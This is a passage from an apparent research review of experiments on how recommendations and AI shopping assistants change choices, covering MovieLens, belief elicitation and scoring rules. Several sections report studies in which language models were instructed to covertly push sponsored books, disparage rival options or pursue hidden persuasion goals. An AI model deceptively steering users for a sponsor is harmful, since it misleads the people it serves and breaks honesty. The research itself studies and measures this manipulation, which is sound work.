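Wan and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their experiment at an American retailer of clothing and home goods. For nine weeks in 2015, half the visitors saw four recommended products on each product page and the other half saw none. Visitors bought something in 6.1% of product searches with recommendations and 6.0% without. The researchers wanted to know whether the gain came from finding more suitable products, from easier navigation or from seeing more product information. They measured suitability with the retailer's affinity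 score, which reflects how often past visitors had viewed or bought two products together.

The main estimate by Wan and colleagues in effect divides the gain in purchases by the rise in the average affinity score of the products viewed, which attributes the whole gain to more suitable products. They repeat the calculation with a measure of taste fit and several measures of price, and most of these also appear to increase purchases. With only one random assignment, such calculations cannot show which factor caused the gain, because each assumes that the whole gain came through the factor it measures. For this reason, they call the estimates for taste fit and price merely suggestive. They defend the affinity-score estimate on the grounds that they randomised the recommendations, but randomisation does not stop recommendations from affecting purchases in other ways.

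The test of whether recommendations only make navigation easier is more convincing. Displaying a link to a product raised the chance that visitors viewed it by 4.1 percentage points if the product was closely related and by 1.3 points if it was loosely related. If recommendations only saved clicks, the two effects should be equal. Assuming a link saves equal effort in both cases, convenience could explain at most about a third of the extra views of closely related products.

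### Exposure and information in other markets

Wan and colleagues mainly conclude that recommendations help people find products of higher value, which is largely a claim about exposure. A link shows a visitor a suitable skirt that they would have liked anyway. Wan and colleagues had no exposure-only group, so they could not tell whether recommending the skirt also raised visitors' opinion of it. They also cite a mediation analysis of another field experiment, in which Li, Grahl and Hinz found that recommendations increased purchases by affecting the breadth and depth of consideration sets. In both cases, exposure seems to have mattered more than it did on MovieLens. That is plausible for the clothing retailer, which sold over 35,000 products online, most of them presumably unknown to any given visitor.

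Honka and colleagues likewise found that, in American banking, exposure matters most. They used detailed data on how people shopped for bank accounts to fit a model in which a customer first becomes aware of banks, then considers some of them and finally chooses one. Advertising worked mainly by making people aware of more banks, after which they searched more and found better alternatives. Because the study was not an experiment, its separation of the stages depends on the model's assumptions about how people search, whereas the MovieLens design uses random assignment.

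Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, compared experienced and inexperienced buyers. An ad that tells people what a product is like should have little effect on those who have already tried it, while an ad that makes the product prestigious should influence both groups. Ads for a newly launched yogurt mainly affected people who had never bought it, and Ackerberg concluded that they worked mostly by informing. This test separates information from something close to a preference shift, but it does not separate information from exposure, because people who have never bought a yogurt may never have heard of it. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, add that the test cannot distinguish what an ad states from what buyers infer from the firm's decision to advertise.

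### Randomising the information

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by holding exposure fixed and randomising what people learn. Sahni and Nair did this on the mobile app of Zomato, a restaurant search service, with about 200,000 users in 13 Asian cities. Some users saw a restaurant's listing labelled as an ad, while others saw the same listing in the same position without the label. The label increased calls to the restaurant by 77%.

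The experiment also showed that exposure and information affected different stages. Displaying the listing mainly increased visits to the restaurant's page, while the label mainly turned visits into calls. Sahni and Nair suggest that users take advertising as a sign of quality, because good restaurants gain more from attracting new customers who may return. Consistent with this, the label had more effect for restaurants with few ratings and for users searching away from their usual city. If the label had worked by catching users' attention instead, it should have increased page visits most. The researchers did not ask users what they expected of the restaurants, so the change in belief is inferred from the calls.

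Ratings can serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier video-on-demand experiment in which Godinho de Matos and colleagues altered the number of likes displayed beside films. The false numbers changed what viewers chose, regardless of the films' quality, but later likes soon moved the films back to their proper ranks.

Information can also change choices without making people better off on average. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested rating systems in an online experiment and measured what buyers earned from their choices. When all buyers had the same tastes, ratings raised earnings by improving matches. When tastes differed, ratings averaged over all buyers left average earnings unchanged and shifted earnings towards whichever type of buyer the early ratings happened to favour.

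*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) describes how to combine randomised information with another treatment. The researcher measures the treatment's effect twice, once when people draw their own conclusions and once when everyone is told the fact they might have inferred. On a film site, this would mean comparing recommended films with exposure-only films, both with and without the predicted rating shown for all of them. If showing the ratings removed most of the recommended films' advantage, that advantage depended largely on what users had learned or guessed about the ratings. Part of the drop could also be an interaction, since seeing a rating may change how users respond to a recommendation.

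Such an experiment randomises a message, and users may ignore it, disbelieve it or act on it without changing what they expect. A predicted rating of 4.5 stars could lead someone to watch a film by making it look like the default choice. The researchers would still have to ask users about their expectations to find out whether the message changed them.

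## Whether stated beliefs can be trusted

Aridor and colleagues did not pay MovieLens users for accurate answers, so users had no financial reason to think carefully before predicting, say, 3.5 stars for a war drama. The researchers assumed that users answered truthfully, because false answers would only worsen the recommendations those users received. This assumption is reasonable for regular users of a free film site. But even sincere answers can mislead a researcher if people mean different things by the same answer, or if the question changes what they think.

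### Rating, certainty and probability questions

An expected rating is quick to give, and MovieLens users already knew the star scale. But an expected rating leaves out how uncertain people are, which can affect their choice as much as the expectation does. It is also unclear what people report when asked for one. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance they will give a film four stars and a 40% chance they will give it one star has an average expectation of 2.8 stars, but may well answer "four", the most likely rating.

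A certainty question, like the one on MovieLens, captures some of the uncertainty, but one person's 4 on a five-point scale may be another's 2. Comparing films within each user removes such differences if each user applies the scale consistently. The answers are still not the standard deviations that the model of choice requires.

A probability question does have a fixed scale. A 70% chance of giving a film at least four stars means the same for every user, and a few such questions with different thresholds reveal both the average and the spread of a user's belief. Manski recommended this approach, but it demands more effort from users. Many people find probabilities difficult, and those who are unsure tend to answer near 50%. Three thresholds for each of ten films would also mean thirty questions per visit, and MovieLens users completed only about four surveys each, even though those surveys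 had far fewer questions.

### Paying for accurate answers

Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts. A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets the payment from the forecast and the outcome, designed so that people do best by reporting what they believe. The traditional quadratic scoring rule deducts money according to how far the forecast was from the outcome. Holt (2026) explains in *Belief elicitation and learning* that a cautious person can avoid uncertainty about the payment by reporting equal probabilities for every outcome, since the deduction is then the same whatever happens.

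The binarized scoring rule avoids this problem in theory. It offers a fixed prize, and a better forecast raises the chance of winning it. A person who reports probability $q$ for an event wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it does not. If the person really believes the probability is $p$, their overall chance of winning is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The table shows the chances for a person who believes that the event is 80% likely.

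| Reported probability | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With a prize of $8, someone who believes an event is 80% likely earns $6.72 on average by reporting 80% and $6.64 by reporting 70%, so being ten points off costs them eight cents.

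Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by telling students the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as eight in ten, and then asking them to report that chance. They told all the students that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning the prize. They also showed some students the chances of winning with each possible answer.

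Participants who saw the figures for their chance of winning misreported the stated probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the extra errors were mostly towards the middle. This may be because reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points if the event happens but raises it by fifteen if it does not, which looks like a good trade to anyone who does not weigh the two cases by their likelihood. A calculator that did the weighing reduced the errors, but hiding the figures reduced them more.

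Answers that drift to the middle can hide a change in beliefs. Suppose an assistant raises a student's estimate that the K will suit them from 60% to 80%, but the student always reports a number halfway between the true belief and 50%. The researcher then records a rise from 55% to 65%, half the true effect. Danz and colleagues found such a distortion when they repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original experiment, but this difference disappeared when the figures were given.

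The practical lesson is to tell people that honest answers are in their financial interest and to give the formula only to those who ask for it. One of the 60 students who had not seen the figures asked. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular paid methods discourage truthful answers.

In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a list of simple choices instead. In each row, the person chooses between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a stated probability, and that probability rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Someone who switches to the stated probability at 70% thinks the event is about 70% likely. For a number such as a rating, Healy suggests paying a fixed sum if the guess falls within a set margin of the truth. This is easy to explain, but it rewards naming the most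 likely range, not the average.

### Checking forecasts against experience

Every scoring rule compares a stated belief with an outcome. Danz and colleagues knew which urn had been selected, but nobody knows how a user would have rated a film they never watched. Scoring only the films that users watch does not solve this, because a user who reports a low expectation and skips the film is never scored on that report. A user who wants the prize may also watch whichever film they find easiest to predict their rating for.

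The evidence from MovieLens has the same gap. Aridor and colleagues found that users' expected ratings equalled, on average, the ratings they gave after watching. Expectations were further from the later rating when users had felt less certain, so their stated certainty was somewhat informative. Users were also more certain about widely rated films and about sequels. This is encouraging, but the comparison with later ratings covers only films that users watched. Someone who wrongly expects to hate musicals will avoid them and never find out. Errors can also cancel out, so a user who overrates thrillers by a star and underrates comedies by a star could still be right on average.

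A researcher can check forecasts by giving some users an option drawn at random. Suppose users state, for each of ten films, the chance that they would give it at least four stars. The researcher then selects one user in twenty at random, draws one of that user's ten films, and pays the user to watch and rate it. Under the binarized rule, a user who said 70% has a 91% chance of the prize if they give the film at least four stars and a 51% chance otherwise. The draw comes after the forecasts and does not depend on them, so users cannot avoid a check by giving a film a low forecast. The researcher also learns how accurate people are about options they would not have chosen.

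Healy describes a related method in which people rank a set of options, and the experimenter draws two at random and gives them the one they ranked higher. This rewards an honest ranking and doesn't require measuring match value, but it does not show whether the person's expectations were right.

When forecasts are scored against ratings, users can adjust their ratings to fit their forecasts, because they supply both. Someone who remembers saying 70% can improve their odds by giving four stars to a film they thought was worth three. One solution is to pay users for watching the film but not for accuracy, which removes the reason to misreport the rating but also gives them less reason to forecast carefully. Another is to ask for a forecast of a costly choice, such as whether a student who borrows the K for two weeks will want to keep it or take £500 instead. Neither solution works for a pension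 plan, because its match value may take decades to emerge.

Users' expectations can also affect their later ratings. In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Rossi and Schleef compared MovieLens ratings from 1995 to 2019 shortly before and after each year's Oscar nominations. Nominated films' ratings fell by about 0.02 stars relative to those of other films. The drop was 0.03 to 0.05 stars when they matched users with similar tastes who rated the same film before and after its nomination. If nominations raise hopes that the films then fail to meet, an assistant's praise could lower later ratings in the same way, making users seem to have overestimated the option slightly more than they really had.

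### How asking and context distort answers

Asking people what they expect or intend to do can change what they do, which researchers call the *mere-measurement effect*. On MovieLens, the exposure effect was 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.3 after adjusting for the exposure-only films that never appeared in a survey. Unless seeing the posters put users off, asking them to predict a rating added at most about 0.3 percentage points, subject to sampling error. Researchers could measure the effect of asking directly by showing some films without asking about them.

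People also tend to give answers close to a number they have just seen, which is known as *anchoring*. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) drew on research about conformity to argue that recommender systems probably affect users' opinions of the items they recommend. It warned that anyone able to plant false recommendations might exploit this effect. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) studied the effect in three laboratory experiments, two of which asked participants about television programmes right after they had watched them. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) treated the influence of displayed recommendations on people's ratings as established and tested ways of displaying ratings to reduce it.

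A MovieLens user who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 beside a top pick on Monday might remember the number on Friday and raise their own answer from 3.5 to 4 without becoming any keener to watch the film. Aridor and colleagues would have counted this anchoring as an effect of information. It cannot have been strong in their experiment unless something else offset it, because recommendations brought answers only 0.015 stars closer to the site's prediction on average. Anchoring would be a serious rival explanation in an experiment that found a larger shift. Asking on a different scale, such as the chance that the user would finish the film, makes a remembered rating less useful.

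Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) measured how much behaviour changed when they told participants what they wanted or expected. Their seven online experiments had about 19,000 participants and covered eleven standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. When the researchers said they expected participants to do more, or less, than they normally would, behaviour shifted by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When they said participants would be doing them a favour by acting this way, it shifted by 0.6.

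The weaker hint is probably closer to what participants pick up in an ordinary study, though probably still stronger than that. But even a small shift matters when the effect under study is tiny. If users' expected ratings for a film have a standard deviation of one star, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations is almost nine times the average movement on MovieLens. The pressure would bias the comparison between recommended and exposure-only films only if it differed between the two sets. That could happen if users recognised the top picks in the next survey and wanted to be polite about them.

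Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such pressure to change a study's conclusion. They asked participants, as a favour, to give higher answers under one treatment and lower answers under the other. Among 236 students and in two online groups, these requests did not eliminate or reverse any of the well-known effects they examined. But in the larger online samples, the requests produced an apparent effect where the researchers expected none. Null or nearly null results in large samples, like the average effect of recommendations on beliefs on MovieLens, are therefore the easiest to distort.

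Finally, people like to appear consistent. A user who predicted three stars on Monday may repeat that answer on Friday even after changing their mind. If half of users did so regardless of their real opinion, a true average shift of 0.03 stars would appear as 0.015. Aridor and colleagues repeated the question for both sets of films, but this does not remove the bias, because the bias hides changes in beliefs instead of creating them. Users who remembered their prediction may also have stuck to it after watching, which could explain some of the agreement between expected and later ratings. Survey experiments testing for this bias suggest that asking the same question before and after a treatment may not affect the results much. Researchers can check by asking a random half of participants only after the treatment.

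Experiments on information use several remedies that address more than one of these problems. A follow-up one to eight weeks later gives people time to forget the displayed number and their own first answer. Researchers can also disguise the follow-up as a separate study, with a generic invitation, a different consent form and unrelated questions at the start, so that participants do not connect it with the treatment. Neutral wording helps conceal what the researcher hopes to find.

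But a test of influence on choice has to record beliefs before the user chooses, and many users will have chosen within a week. Delayed questions therefore work best for unchosen options, or for decisions people make slowly. If beliefs have to be measured immediately, asking about the same belief in two ways at least helps with random error. For example, if a third of the variation in users' expected ratings is noise, a measured association of 1.0 percentage points of viewing per star would really be 1.5. With two measures whose errors are unrelated, researchers can estimate the noise and correct for it.

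### The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset

After the field experiment, the team tried a less demanding way to collect beliefs. From March 2023 to May 2024, they showed users eight films in the second row of the MovieLens home page. Users could ignore the row, or mark a film as unseen and answer the same two questions about it as in the experiment. Aridor and colleagues chose this format because they thought repeated surveys would burden users and leave only the most willing ones.

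At the start of each month, the researchers drew up a pool of films. About 50% were the most popular films of all time in their genres, 25% were the highest rated, 10% were popular recent releases, 10% were quickly gaining ratings, and 5% were chosen at random. Users rarely answered, so in July 2023 the researchers cut the pool from about 10,000 films to about 1,100 to get more answers per film.

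A program filled each user's row from this pool with three random films the user had not rated, four random films from the 100 the site predicted the user would like best, and one recent release. It left out any film the user had already been asked about twice in the past three months.

The team made just over 3 million requests and received 28,457 answers, a response rate of less than 1%. About 22,400 users saw the questions, and 19,182 of them (86%) never answered. Among those who answered at least once, the median user responded to only 3% of requests. The answers cover 7,518 films, an average of fewer than four per film.

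Whether users answered about a film had almost nothing to do with its popularity or how much other users disagreed about it. Aridor and colleagues conclude that there was little selection by film. But users could still have preferred to answer about films that appealed to them personally. On average, 5.9% of the films a user was asked about also appeared among their recommendations at some point, compared with 9.5% of the films they gave beliefs about. People may answer more readily about films that suit them, or those who answer may simply use the site more. GroupLens published the site's predicted ratings and included the unanswered requests, so other researchers can test this.

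The users who never answered are harder to study because the published viewing and recommendation histories cover only people who answered at least once. For those who never answered, an analyst can see which films they were asked about but not which films they later rated.

As in the field experiment, users were more certain about popular films and more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Aridor and colleagues describe these associations as similar in size to those in the experiment. However, if the units are the same, users were 2.8 percentage points more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, compared with 1.0 point for the exposure-only films in the experiment. Users had more time to watch each film than in the experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

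The dataset cannot replace the experiment, because the site did not choose its top picks at random. But the program chose three films in each row at random from the pool. Comparing these films with the other unrated films in the pool would show how much a row of questions affects viewing when users mostly ignore it. If such a row raised viewing about as much as the compulsory survey did, the survey's effect would probably come mostly from seeing the films rather than from predicting a rating.

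## Experiments in which an assistant recommends products

A conversational assistant can do more than a row of film posters, because it can argue for one option and against its rivals. Two linked experiments with eBooks measured how much this matters. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded titles. The readers believed that they would receive the book they chose. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments.)

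Some readers used a search page. The others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. Whenever books appeared, chance made a fifth of them "sponsored". There were five conditions:

- Search placement. Each page of results listed ten books, with the two sponsored ones at the top.
- Chat placement. The assistant displayed five books at a time, generally with the sponsored one first, and every book kept its original catalogue description.
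- Persuasion. The display was the same, but the assistant wrote the descriptions, under instructions to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book and never to admit it.
- Labelled persuasion. The assistant had the same goal, but a warning told readers that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Subtle persuasion. The researchers told the assistant to persuade readers without their noticing, and to keep all the descriptions similar in length.

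After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of books a reader identified as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias have an accuracy of zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the explanation (points) | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
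|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Search placement did not raise the share clearly above the 20% expected by chance. Chat placement did, though the share was not clearly higher than with search placement. Persuasion raised the share by another 34.4 percentage points.

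The share was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a difference that is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so labels could have a worthwhile effect that the experiment was too small to establish. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and subtle conditions about two weeks after the others, with newly recruited readers. Comparing these conditions with plain persuasion therefore assumes that the two groups of readers were alike.

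Few readers noticed the steering, but those who did could usually tell which books the assistant had favoured, with 80% accuracy under plain persuasion. Under labelled persuasion, only 40% reported any bias, even though all of them had been warned. The question used the word "bias", and some may have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count.

All five models were persuasive, with shares from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only about 80 readers per model, the experiment could not show that the models were equally persuasive.

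### Whether persuaded readers also saw more sponsored books

The experiment's design and the assistants' instructions largely prevented the persuasive assistants from displaying sponsored books more often, so the 34 points are unlikely to mix the effect of exposure with the effect of what the assistants wrote. In every chat condition, a search of the catalogue returned five books, one of them sponsored, and the assistant was told to display all five in the order it received them. A reader who asked for more suggestions got five new books, again with one sponsored. Sponsored books therefore made up a fifth of the books displayed in each condition, however long the conversation lasted.

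Under plain persuasion, sponsored books probably got more of readers' attention than their rivals, because their descriptions were on average 67 words longer. The assistant could also mention the sponsored book again in its replies. Salvi and colleagues do not report how many books each group saw or how often the assistants mentioned them.

Still, the experiment controls exposure better than MovieLens did, where a recommended film stayed on the home page and an exposure-only film did not. But it cannot estimate the effect of exposure, because every book a reader could choose was on display and the placement conditions changed only a book's position. Persuasion raised the sponsored share 41.2 points above the 20% baseline. Placement accounts for 6.8 of those points, or about a sixth, and the assistant's words account for the rest. The share due to making readers aware of a book could be quite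 different from the sixth due to position.

Comparing whole groups of readers also avoids a bias from interference between books. Suppose the overall shares apply to readers who saw a single set of five books. Persuasion then gave the sponsored book 61.2% of choices and each rival 9.7% on average, while chat placement gave them 26.8% and 18.3%. Measuring persuasion's effect by the gap between the sponsored book and its average rival would give 43 points, but the sponsored book's share rose by only 34. The other 9 points are the share that each rival lost on average.

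### What the assistants wrote

Salvi and colleagues classified the descriptions by the tactics they contained. Under plain persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of rival books. Claims that a book matched the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of rival books more often contained caveats and warnings (by 55 points) and were more often flat, giving no reason to be interested (by 42 points). Verifiably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points.

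The tactics most closely associated with readers choosing the sponsored book were those that made the rival books look worse. Other things equal, readers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the rivals and 12 points for appeals to the reader's tastes.

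As Salvi and colleagues note, these are associations, because the assistants chose their tactics as they went along. A reader who sounds undecided, for example, might prompt more caveats and also be easier to steer. They also calculate that differences in tactics account for 57% of the gap between plain and subtle persuasion, and that adding measures of style, such as length, raises this to over 90%. Both calculations concern features of the text, so they show which kinds of writing went with sponsored choices but not whether the writing worked by changing what readers expected.

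The descriptions may well have contained accurate information about individual books. But the sponsored book was chosen at random, so the assistant's enthusiasm for it didn't indicate which of the five would suit the reader best. If readers came to believe that the sponsored book was the best match, that belief was on average unfounded.

### What readers expected of the books

Readers rated, on five-point scales, how confident they were that the chosen book was a good fit and how likely they were to read it within a month. Confidence averaged 3.79 under persuasion and 3.84 under chat placement, and likelihood of reading averaged 4.29 and 4.36. Neither difference is significant. The share of readers who kept the book also did not differ significantly across the five conditions.

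Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants really convinced readers, because readers who had merely complied would have given up the book for cash. They may be right, but equal ratings of the chosen books are weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose a reader who sees neutral descriptions expects a thriller to be a 7 out of 10 and a sponsored romance to be a 6, so picks the thriller. The table shows three ways an assistant could get this reader to pick the romance.

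| Case | Expectation for the thriller | Expectation for the romance | Rating of the chosen book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral descriptions | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| The assistant's praise for the romance convinces the reader | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| The assistant's doubts about the thriller convince the reader | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The reader follows the advice without changing their mind | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If praise convinced half of the persuaded readers and doubts convinced the other half, their average rating would be 7, the same as with neutral descriptions. Equal averages therefore don't rule out large changes in belief. A reader who came to think less of the thriller would also give the romance the same rating as a reader who simply followed the assistant's suggestion. Only a question about the thriller could distinguish the two, but the survey covered only the chosen book. This is a serious gap because the most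 successful tactics targeted the books that readers did not choose.

Another weakness of the choice between the book and a dollar is that most readers evidently did not much want the book they had just picked. About two thirds took the dollar, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2 to the book. People who care little about a choice are presumably easier to steer, so the effect could be much smaller for a £900 laptop. The researchers also asked readers not to look the books up online, which made the assistant almost their only source of information.

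The change after the explanation is only a rough measure of how much the choice depended on beliefs that the assistant had created. Under plain persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 readers who had kept the book switched to the dollar, and 5 readers switched the other way. But the share keeping the book also fell by 3.2 points under chat placement, where the assistant had not favoured any book, so part of the fall under plain persuasion is probably due to irritation at learning about the sponsorship. Some readers may also have stuck with the book to seem consistent, which would hide a loss of faith in it.

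### Different explanations for the same options

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, kept exposure constant and varied what the system wrote about the options. They ran two studies, one with instant coffee and one with hotels in Vienna, with a total of 529 participants. Participants first stated what they wanted, such as a dark roast or a hotel with a pool. The system then showed four options in random order, all matching the participant's most important wishes equally well. Two of the four had a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. The system used invented brand names instead of real ones and showed no prices.

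A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. What it wrote about the two greener options depended on the condition:

- In the baseline, it mentioned only how the option matched the participant's wishes, and 51% of participants chose a greener option.
- With plain disclosure, it also named the feature, for instance a hotel's Green Key certificate, and 54% chose a greener option.
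- With framing, it described the benefit of the feature, such as helping to preserve the planet, and 69% chose a greener option.
- With a social norm, it wrote that many other customers had chosen the option for this feature, and 67% chose a greener option.

The number and type of options were the same in every condition, so exposure cannot explain the differences. A green badge marked the two greener options in all conditions except the baseline. The badge may have added to the effects measured against the baseline, but not to the difference between framing and plain disclosure. Framing and social norms brought the share to between 62% and 71% for both coffee and hotels, and there was no sign that the effects differed between the two.

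Participants also reported that choosing was easier with framing and, to a lesser extent, with a social norm. Plain disclosure made the explanations seem more useful but did not clearly make the choice easier. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that framing and the social norm changed how participants decided rather than what they believed, by helping them choose between equally suitable options.

The experiment did not test this directly, because it did not ask participants what they expected of each option. The explanations also differed in content as well as style. Many people probably do not know what a Green Key certificate involves, so a sentence about reducing environmental harm gives them new information. The social norm adds a claim about popularity, which a participant could reasonably take as a sign of quality. The model had no evidence for that claim, because the prompt included the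 participant's wishes and the option's attributes but no data on what other customers had chosen. A check of the explanations covered the environmental claims, almost all of which matched the option's recorded attributes.

Framing could also have shifted preferences by making participants care more about the environment at that moment. The choices were hypothetical, and participants gave up little by choosing the greener hotel, so it is unclear whether the wording would matter as much if that hotel cost £20 more. The experiment also does not show that plain disclosure is useless. With about 130 participants per condition, the estimate is compatible with a rise from 51% to roughly 65%.

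### Steering without praise

In a behavioural experiment, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) found that conversational AI could shift what consumers chose without their noticing (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*). They call this a shift in "consumer preferences", but economists often use that phrase for whatever people pick, so the result does not imply that participants came to want different things. Salvi and colleagues consider the earlier experiments on steering consumers limited because they used simple two-way choices or constrained laboratory settings.

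An assistant may be able to steer users toward a product through the questions it asks, without praising the product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated users and invented products. One program asked the user which of two features mattered more. A second program, which had no information about which product was sponsored, made a recommendation based on the answer.

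In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, while its rival is better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the third feature can truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends the sponsored pair. On Li's utility scale, the sponsored pair gives this user 0.525, while the rival would have given 0.760.

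Across 40 test cases, the recommending program picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after questions designed to hide the rival's strength. Merely telling the questioning program that the platform would profit from one product, while asking it to remain helpful, had no effect. The test provides little evidence about how often real assistants do this or how real shoppers would respond. But it shows that someone who examined only the final recommendation could miss the influence, because the recommendation followed sensibly from the user's answer.

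Choosing which products to display side by side could also steer users. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, recount that sales of a Williams-Sonoma bread maker rose after the retailer introduced a larger, more expensive one, although the original's price and quality had not changed. In their theoretical model, an assistant accurately picks the two best products for each shopper, who then gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. A shopper who would choose a premium product over a cheap one may switch to a mid-range product when the assistant displays it beside the premium one, because the premium product's price now stands out more. For some shoppers, the lost quality is worth more than the money saved.

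This complicates the split between exposure and information. Adding an option to a list can change how a user weighs the features of the options already there, even if the assistant doesn't comment on any of them. The eBook experiment avoids this problem by filling each display the same way in every chat condition, but an experiment in which one assistant lists more products than another would still have it.

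### Experiments with real purchases

Retailers can observe what people buy with their own money. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments with seven uses of generative AI on an online retail platform. One, in September and October 2023, tested a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. The sample was 44,000 randomly selected consumers who had contacted customer service about products that the platform itself sold. Others tested AI that refined shoppers' search queries, added to product descriptions written by people, or translated for human service agents in real time.

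Customer service chatbots and refined search probably affect sales in different ways. Someone who contacts customer service about a product usually has it in mind already, so a chatbot's answers can do little to widen the consideration set. If the answers increase sales, it is probably because they inform shoppers and come quickly enough that fewer give up. Refined search changes which products appear. But the two experiments involved different shoppers at different stages of a purchase, so comparing their effects on sales would not separate the effect of exposure from that of information.

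Other research on AI search suggests that it influences choice by changing which options people see. Guo and colleagues cite work in which AI-enhanced search increased purchases by turning shoppers' needs into effective queries, and other work in which suggested queries widened the range of products that people considered and consumed. But they also cite a field experiment by Long and colleagues in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search.

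Neither the eBook experiment nor the sustainability studies required people to spend their own money. Sales figures can show whether such effects persist when they do, but not what buyers thought of the products they passed over. The eBook experiment did not measure this either, so changed beliefs could account for almost all of the 34 points that persuasion added beyond placement, or almost none. Salvi and colleagues note that most earlier research on AI persuasion measured what people thought about social and political issues, not about products they were choosing between.

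## Experiments that measure beliefs before and after a conversation

Other experiments ask people what they believe before they talk to an AI model and again afterwards, whereas the eBook experiment asked readers only about the book they had chosen, and only after the choice. As on MovieLens, answers can change merely because people answer the same question twice, so researchers compare the change with that in another group. What they can conclude depends on what the other group did instead.

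### Slanted cards as a baseline

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. About two thirds of participants talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a particular fund. The rest read cards.

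In the British and American finance experiments, participants read short descriptions of two invented funds. The Global Market Fund held 500 large companies, while the riskier Future Innovation Fund held newer technology companies. Participants divided a hypothetical £1,000 or $1,000 between the two. They then either discussed the investment with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over six cards. Afterward, both groups divided the money again.

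The cards were as one-sided as the model. If they favoured the riskier fund, three argued for it and three argued against its rival. This makes them a better baseline than no contact, because card readers, like people who talked to the model, spent several minutes on the topic and met one-sided arguments, which a newspaper column could also provide. Comparing the two groups therefore comes closer to showing what the model adds to one-sided reading. Everyone in the finance and health experiments also read about both options at the start, so exposure was the same in all groups.

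The comparison did not hold the arguments constant, because the model could make more arguments than the cards, answer objections and respond to what the participant cared about. The cards also recommended an option, so the people who saw them were not an exposure-only group. If the cards and the model had been equally persuasive, the comparison would have shown no effect, even if both had changed many people's minds.

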